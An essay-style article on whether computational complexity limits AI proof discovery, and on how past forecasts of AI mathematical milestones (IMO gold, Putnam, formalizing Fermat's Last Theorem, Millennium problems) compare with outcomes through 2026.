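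Restricting the language doesn't necessarily make the problem practical. Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers and addition but leaves out multiplication. It can express the fact that every number is even or odd, but it can't define the primes. An algorithm can decide every statement in it. However, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that for any such algorithm, and for every sufficiently large length n, some statement of length n takes more than

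$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps, where c is a fixed positive constant. To see how fast this grows, suppose that c were 0.1. For a statement of 50 symbols, the formula gives about 4 billion steps, which a laptop can manage. For 100 symbols it gives about 10^308, far more than any computer could ever carry out.

Dean and Naibo also note that modern AI hardware can't escape these limits by doing many calculations at once, because a chip can do only a fixed number at a time, while the work grows without bound.

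### Do people face the same limits?

*Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a later account of Dean and Naibo's argument written for a mathematics newsletter, includes a reply from a reader who described himself as a logician. He agreed that computational complexity would keep AI from having godlike powers, but he didn't see why it would stop AI from finding proofs much faster than people do. He wrote that people also use a kind of brute force when they search for an idea, and that AI may eventually match it.

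Yang-Hui He similarly proposes defining inspiration as experience and trial and error combined with random firings of thought, which makes it sound more like something a computer could have. He also points out that undecidable statements have never deterred most mathematicians, because plenty of provable ones remain.

The reply does little to weaken Dean and Naibo's claim that proof discovery will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. They don't say that people will stay ahead, so a forecaster can accept every premise and still predict that machines will soon prove nearly all new theorems, with some statements remaining out of reach for both people and machines.

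The argument is more useful as a warning against expecting much from speed alone. In a blind search, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If there are ten moves to choose from at each step, a computer that can examine 10^12 possibilities can search 12 steps deep, and one a thousand times faster gets only three steps further. But if better judgement reduces the choice from ten moves to two, the original computer can search about 40 steps deep, since 2^40 is roughly 10^12. The complexity results rule out a method that works this well for every statement, but they leave open the possibility of one that works for the statements people want to prove.

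### Worst cases and the problems people choose

A hard general problem can contain easy special cases, and Dean and Naibo give an example from the search for primes. Numbers of the form 2^m − 1 have a test of their own, the Lucas–Lehmer test. For 31, which is 2^5 − 1, start with 4. At each step, square the number, subtract 2, and keep the remainder after dividing by 31. This gives

$$4\to 14\to 8\to 0.$$

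For an odd prime m, 2^m − 1 is prime exactly when the remainder is zero after m − 2 steps. For m = 5, the remainder is zero after three steps, so 31 is prime. For 2^127 − 1, which has 39 digits, the test takes 125 steps. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root would take about 10^19 divisions.

The questions mathematicians care about might also be easier than arbitrary statements, or harder. Dean and Naibo take both possibilities seriously and call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements that mathematicians are likely to ask about. No such theory exists, so nobody knows how to check the assumption behind their first premise. Their own wording has also become more cautious. In 2024 they wrote that the general problem accurately measures the difficulty of finding proofs, but in their later summary they say that it approximates this difficulty.

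Their own examples show how misleading the worst case can be. One concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two numbers add up to the square of the third. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues showed that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be colored red and blue so that no triple is all one color, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. They turned the problem into a formula in which each variable represents whether a number is red. For the triple 3, 4 and 5, the formula requires at least one red number and at least one blue one.

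The final formula had 3,745 variables, which allows about 10^1127 colorings, far too many for any computer to check one at a time. Although problems of this logical type are among the standard examples of intractability, the program proved that no coloring works by ruling out enormous groups of them together. The proof took about four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores, and fills more than 200 terabytes.

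Google DeepMind's FunSearch did something similar on a problem about sets of points in which no three are evenly spaced. In eight dimensions, there are about 10^1975 sets to consider. FunSearch found a set of 512 points after roughly 2.5 million rounds of writing and testing programs, beating the previous record of 496. Dean and Naibo call both results brute force because the methods were general and tested an enormous number of candidates. But they admit that the programs examined only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and they don't know whether the results were due to the method, the problem or luck.

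Worst-case difficulty matters even less for exploration. No program can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable, but a program can list all the provable statements by working through every possible proof in order of length. An explorer can abandon any question that turns out to be too hard, as people do. The explorer's main difficulty is picking the worthwhile theorems from an endless list of correct ones, which the complexity results don't cover. Dean and Naibo themselves say that finding conjectures doesn't require the unbounded search that makes proof discovery hard.

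### The logical form of the 2026 results

Dean and Naibo support their theoretical argument with an observation about past successes. In their examples, a computer settled a statement of the form "there exists an object with property P", where a program can easily check the property. If such a statement is true, a program that tests one candidate after another will eventually find the object. Many famous questions don't have this form. Goldbach's conjecture is about every even number, so checking examples can refute it but can't prove it. Others have the form "for every n there exists an m", which no finite number of examples can settle either way. Dean and Naibo wrote that they knew of no significant open question of these harder forms that automated methods had resolved.

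Some results of 2026 still fit the pattern. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a single formula that a computer can check, so a blind search could in principle have found it. Erdős problem 1, on sets of numbers with distinct sums, does not fit. Astra proved that the fraction in the problem can be as small as one likes. A computer could in principle find a suitable set for one-tenth or one-hundredth, but no number of such sets would prove the statement for every fraction, so Astra needed a general argument.

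The Navier–Stokes proof, if mathematicians accept it, would be a more direct challenge. Dean and Naibo used the Millennium problems as their main example of questions everyone considers significant. They allowed that a newspaper might announce an automated solution to one at any time, but expected it to come from something like brute force. OpenAI's 10,000 agents may look like an example of this. But their claim is no use for forecasting if any search through possible proofs counts as brute force, because a machine could never find a proof any other way.

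Dean and Naibo draw a more useful contrast between the methods they had seen machines use and the ways people have usually settled long-standing questions. Mathematicians have reasoned by analogy, borrowed methods from apparently unrelated fields, or developed new abstract theories. OpenAI's model borrowed from another field to disprove the unit distance conjecture, so machines are no longer confined to the methods Dean and Naibo had seen.

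Developing a new theory is a different task. Évariste Galois, for example, introduced groups of permutations to explain why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and mathematicians later built a large part of modern algebra on the idea of a group. The AI results of 2026 perhaps include proofs of comparable difficulty, but so far no new concept that mathematicians have taken up in that way.

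## How dated forecasts about mathematics have fared

Herbert Simon predicted in a November 1957 lecture, which he and Allen Newell published in 1958, that a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. They also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within the same period. Their main evidence was their own program, the Logic Theorist, which had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. These were theorems of elementary logic that people had known for decades.

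Historians usually judge the forecast against the Robbins conjecture, whose solution Urban, in his interview with Muehlhauser, called the best-known result of automated theorem proving. It concerns an addition that is commutative and associative, together with an operation n that satisfies

$$n\big(n(x+y)+n(x+n(y))\big)=x.$$

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In October 1996 William McCune's program EQP answered a question that Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s, which was whether a small set of equations that hold in the ordinary logic of "or" and "not" implies all of that logic's other laws. EQP proved that it does, after about eight days of computing. If that proof counts as the theorem they forecast, Simon and Newell were 28 years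 too early. Their chess forecast missed by about as much, since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The verdict changes if the forecast is read differently. In the 1960s, close to the deadline, an interactive prover called SAM printed a lemma that helped its users settle an open question in algebra, though few people would call the result important. If "discover" means that the computer has to come up with the statement as well as the proof, EQP doesn't qualify, because Robbins had supplied the question, and the forecast is still unfulfilled after 68 years.

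### Gowers's golden age

In 2000 Timothy Gowers predicted, without giving specific years, that computers would first take over the routine parts of mathematical research while mathematicians kept the deeper ideas. He thought this partnership would be a golden age but was unlikely to last long. He expected computers to become good enough at proving theorems during the next century to transform pure mathematics completely.

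In April 2026, mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University announced that the golden age was beginning, The Decoder reports. They had combined logic solvers, code written by language models, and formal proof checking to solve an open problem in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that large structures must contain. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London said that in one day with GPT-5.5 Pro he did routine work that would once have taken him weeks, and that he felt more like a conductor than a whole orchestra.

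Seven months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

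Gowers forecast a short golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics. If Alpöge's experience becomes typical, that age will have been very short. The forecast can't be scored, because one collaboration doesn't establish what is typical and Gowers never said how short he meant. But he got the order of events right a quarter of a century ahead.

### Urban's bets

Urban's forecasts are easier to judge because he tied them to numbers. In 2013 he predicted that by 2033 provers would prove 80 percent of the theorems in both the Mizar and Flyspeck libraries, using the same hardware and library versions. He also told Muehlhauser that AI predictions usually come true but often take longer than expected.

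In a 2014 talk in Paris, Urban added a checkpoint of 60 percent on Mizar and Flyspeck within ten years. His 2022 slides marked it as done in 2021, three years early. The published result under the old time limit was 58.4 percent, but it used newer machines and covered only Mizar. That is close enough to count as a success for Mizar, though the Flyspeck part remains unsettled. The 80 percent forecast is due in seven years.

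In 2016 Urban told the logician Harvey Friedman that he had no "Nate-Silver-style" statistics to support a related bet. He said he saw no good way to prove such beliefs, so he expressed them as bets. Friedman then asked when a machine with a library of undergraduate and graduate mathematics would prove Fermat's Last Theorem given only its statement, but Urban declined to predict this publicly.

By 2022 he had changed his mind. His slides gave 2050 for a human-assisted formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and 2070 for a fully automated proof, and he wondered whether these dates were conservative. The formalization was completed in 2026, about 24 years early. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Specialists had not expected it either. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was leading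 a project with the same goal, which people expected to take at least five years, according to Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*.

The 2070 forecast may never have a clear outcome. Urban noted that a fully automated proof is hard to define precisely. Language models have made this harder, because a model whose training data covers Andrew Wiles's proof could reproduce the main ideas without having found them. A fair test would need a model trained only on mathematics from before the proof.

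In 2013 Urban thought that computers could learn to read most mathematical textbooks within 20 years. In 2014 he bet that within 25 years they would correctly translate half of the main statements in master's-level textbooks into formal language. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban 2026) describes formalizing a large part of Munkres's standard topology textbook. A language model wrote formal text, a proof checker reported the errors, and the model tried again. Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 this loop produced about 130,000 lines, for a subscription cost of about $100.

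One textbook is less than half the curriculum, and nobody has published the count that would settle the bet, but it would be surprising if settling it took until 2039. Urban was right that machines would learn to read textbooks, though they did it much faster than he expected and by a somewhat different route. He had been counting on matched texts and stronger provers, while the topology project used a general language model with a little-known proof assistant and a basic library.

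### The Sylow theorems as a test

In the same year as Urban's interview, Jonah Sinick, who had a background in pure mathematics, argued that there had been little meaningful progress toward general AI. He knew of no program that could prove theorems requiring ideas unless people helped it or had tailored it to one theorem. He relied partly on Gowers, who had just said that his own new program could solve only very routine problems.

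Sinick proposed the Sylow theorems as a test. They guarantee that a finite group contains subgroups of certain sizes, and their proofs are short but ingenious. If a program could find such proofs, he would have considered that strong evidence of progress.

Commenters offered counterexamples, including the computer proof of the Robbins conjecture and a program that generated theorems of plane geometry. One pointed out that Gowers's project aimed to produce readable proofs, not to match the strongest provers, and Sinick accepted the point. Another commenter listed milestones that seemed possible without human-level mathematics, such as a program beating the world champion at Go and much better machine translation. Both happened within a few years.

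Sinick set no date, so his claim can't be scored as a forecast. It was roughly right about 2013 but a poor guide to the next decade, because weak results from one kind of program were little evidence of what another kind would do. His test is also no longer useful, since a current model will have been trained on many textbooks that contain the proofs.

### A gold medal by 2025

Contest problems avoid this difficulty because they are new each year. In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a question on which their predictions differed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest time limits in at least one year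 from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

Christiano based his forecast on a look at past problems and medal thresholds, and said there was almost no trend to extrapolate. One commenter gave 30 percent and, when asked why, said it was just an intuition. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought a gold might come from dedicated solvers for geometry and certain kinds of algebra, plus a few easy problems.

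The gold-medal clause resolved in Yudkowsky's favor in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored exactly at the gold threshold. A prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. The IMO Grand Challenge, on which the bet was based, also required the AI to be open source before the contest began, which could have reversed the outcome. Yudkowsky had noticed this requirement in advance and said his forecast was about whether the technical capability existed.

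Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those four years. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with two exceptions. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

That exception applied in 2024, when problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved, but failed to solve problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted as the hardest, and neither of the gold-medal systems solved it. Christiano had considered it almost equally unlikely that an AI would solve the hardest problem and that one would win gold. He was right about the hardest problem but badly surprised by the gold medal.

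A larger group made the same mistake in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance of an AI gold medal by 2025, and their median date was 2035. The AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance, and their median date was 2030.

### Scoring a probability

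An event that had a low probability can still happen, so a single surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

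For the gold medal, Christiano's score is (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846 and Yudkowsky's is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Score, given the gold | Score if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| The commenter with an intuition | 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |

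All five did much worse than a coin toss. Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem scored an excellent 0.0016, but his average over the two questions was 0.424.

The ranking on a single event is weak evidence of skill, because whoever gave the highest probability scores best if the event happens. The score is useful over many questions, since forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p worsens the expected score by (p − q)². If the true chance of gold had been 8 percent, Yudkowsky's forecast of 16 percent would have worsened his expected score by only 0.0064 per question. Distinguishing the two men's judgement from luck would then take about 180 independent questions of this kind.

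Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a similarly modest measure in advance. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit for a gold medal, because he had given it twice the probability:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1,\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13.$$

Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. He had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. Few forecasters say beforehand how a result would change their other beliefs, but doing so makes the result much more informative.

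### Bets on research papers

In March 2025, four months before the gold medals, Daniel Litt bet against AI producing top-level research by 2030. He gave Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, 3:1 odds, which make sense only for someone at least 75 percent sure of winning.

Litt and Besiroglu describe the terms slightly differently. Litt says that AI would have to write papers autonomously that are comparable to the best few published in 2025, at about the cost of human experts. Besiroglu (2025) gives more specific terms in the market description of *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*. The papers must be in number theory and match those in *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI gets $100,000 of computing per paper and no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt is the judge.

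About a year later Litt wrote that he expected to lose, in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. Although he had followed the field closely, he said he had been poorly calibrated about the models that already existed, let alone future ones. In January 2026 he had put the models at about the level of a contest problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) calls that judgement obsolete by May.

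The bet is still open. The Riemann proof is in number theory and would presumably satisfy any journal's standard of importance, but Alpöge chose the approach, so it doesn't meet the condition about guidance. Litt could also lose without AI having learned to explore, because the terms don't require a model to make an interesting new definition or ask the right question, which he wondered about in the same statement.

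Christian Szegedy was much more optimistic. From a comparison with chess and Go, he projected superhuman theorem proving by about 2030, and he later moved his date for a superhuman AI mathematician forward to 2026. He expected a system to learn mathematics by translating the existing literature into formal language. Whether the 2026 forecast has come true depends on what "superhuman" means. AI systems have now proved theorems that no one had been able to prove, but they still fail on most of the hard problems people give them. Even Jacob Tsimerman, who told Understanding AI in July 2026 that AI would overtake professional mathematicians very soon, implied that it had not done so yet. Szegedy's original date of about 2030 looks much more likely to be met than it did when he gave it, at least for theorem proving.

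Terence Tao's short-range forecasts have done well. In 2023 he predicted that by 2026 AI could be a reliable coauthor in mathematical research, and The Decoder considers this accurate. A stricter judge would have some doubts about "reliable", because the First Proof referees read many confident but faulty proofs in 2026. In late 2025 Tao told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and try thousands of conjectures, solving many and perhaps a few famous ones. OpenAI's October 2026 release was a sweep of this kind, but the company claimed full solutions to only a couple of hundred problems.

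### What surveys of AI researchers expected

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would match the best contestants in the Putnam competition in about 34 years, or around 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best human. DeepSeek reported its own results, and the problems were already public, but even with a generous allowance for that, the median estimate was more than two decades too late.

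Survey respondents also estimated when AI would routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Their median estimate was about 43 years, or 2059. This forecast comes closer to automated theory exploration than any other in the surveys and bets described here, although a system could generate publishable theorems without inventing new concepts. Nobody has yet shown that a system meets this standard.

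AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. The respondents gave AI at least an even chance of succeeding at all but four of 39 tasks within ten years, according to Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology*. Solving long-standing mathematical problems was one of the four exceptions, but AI systems began doing so less than three years later.

Answers to the survey also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave an even chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance of every occupation being fully automated by 2116, 69 years later, although the two events sound nearly the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier.

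In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 earlier dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to matter but too far away for anyone to check soon. Urban's round numbers of 20 and 25 years for mathematics fall in the same range, though this doesn't make them wrong.

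Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people have repeated this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced the finding to a spreadsheet error. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used to separate experts from non-experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. They agreed it was a mistake. Forecasters therefore can't use the study to decide whether to trust experts.

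### Do the errors follow a pattern?

The forecasts with a date and a reasonably clear outcome seem to divide by decade.

| Made | Event | Forecast date | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 28 years too early |
| 2014 | 60% of Mizar theorems (Urban) | 2024 | 58.4%, published in 2023 | Close |
| 2016 | Best human level at the Putnam (survey median) | 2050 | 2025 | About 25 years too late |
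| 2022 | IMO gold (superforecasters' median) | 2035 | 2025 | 10 years too late |
| 2022 | IMO gold (experts' median) | 2030 | 2025 | 5 years too late |
| 2022 | Fermat's Last Theorem formalized (Urban) | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late |
| 2023 | Reliable AI coauthor (Tao) | 2026 | 2026 | Close |

So far, recent long-range forecasts can be shown to be wrong only if their dates were too late. A forecast made in 2016 for 2050 can be scored in 2026 only if the event has already happened, in which case the date was too late. If the event won't happen until 2070, the date is 20 years too early, but nobody will find out for decades. The table therefore doesn't justify concluding that forecasters used to be too optimistic and are now too cautious, or moving today's dates closer.

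The errors in the four late forecasts are also related. The Putnam, Olympiad and Fermat forecasts were all too late because language models became good at mathematics much faster than people expected, and anyone who didn't foresee this would have been late on all of them. The errors are better evidence that one large change surprised almost everybody than that forecasters are persistently cautious.

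Selective memory also biases the record. People still quote Simon and Newell because they were famous and very wrong. A researcher who said in 1958 that computers would prove nothing important for forty years would have been nearly right, but would probably not be remembered for it. The tournament and the surveys are less prone to this bias because their organizers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers.

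The closest forecasts were Urban's checkpoint, which extended a measured series by ten years, and Tao's, which covered only three years. Two cases are too few to tell whether measurement or a short horizon made them more accurate. Urban knew the field as well as anyone, yet his Fermat date was off by 24 years, which suggests that expertise alone wasn't enough.

The type of target may matter more. Every event in the table involves proving or formalizing statements that people supplied, or helping people with their research. Forecasters' dates for these events were too late because a new method worked on many such tasks at once. No machine has yet met the forecasts that require it to find the theorems, such as the 2059 survey date and the strict reading of Simon and Newell. The record therefore doesn't show whether such forecasts tend to be too early or too late, although the strict reading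 has already missed its date by more than half a century.

### The latest forecasts

In June 2026, the median forecast of the 17 Metaculus forecasters on the Millennium problem question was December 2035, and the middle half of their forecast ran from before 2030 to August 2045. That median now looks very late, though the question still hasn't clearly resolved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) announced the Navier–Stokes result as a solution in September, but in November Hindustan Times still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven problems solved.

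The evidence that the Riemann proof is correct is stronger. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that support Lean and its library certified the formal statement and proof of the classical hypothesis as correct one day after the proof's release. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement, but the account of the certification is more specific and mentions two independent tools that compared his statement with the library's. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* also says that specialists had certified it. For Metaculus, the obstacle is the AI's independence, since Alpöge steered the work. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize, and its president said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era".

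Other forecasts are about the next few years. The play-money market on Litt's bet, which has 293 traders, has stood at 63 percent. In March 2026 Litt told The World, for its article *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role*, that he expected AI to do high-quality autonomous research within five years. He didn't expect automatic formalization to be practical in every area of mathematics within the next couple of years, which already looks cautious given the work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Gowers now fears that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously without any human community really understanding it.

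An MIT survey published on 29 October 2026 asked 268 young mathematicians, mostly graduate students, how their chances of staying in mathematics had changed since mid-July. About 70 percent had become more doubtful and 9 percent more hopeful, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. The respondents answered three weeks before the Riemann announcement.
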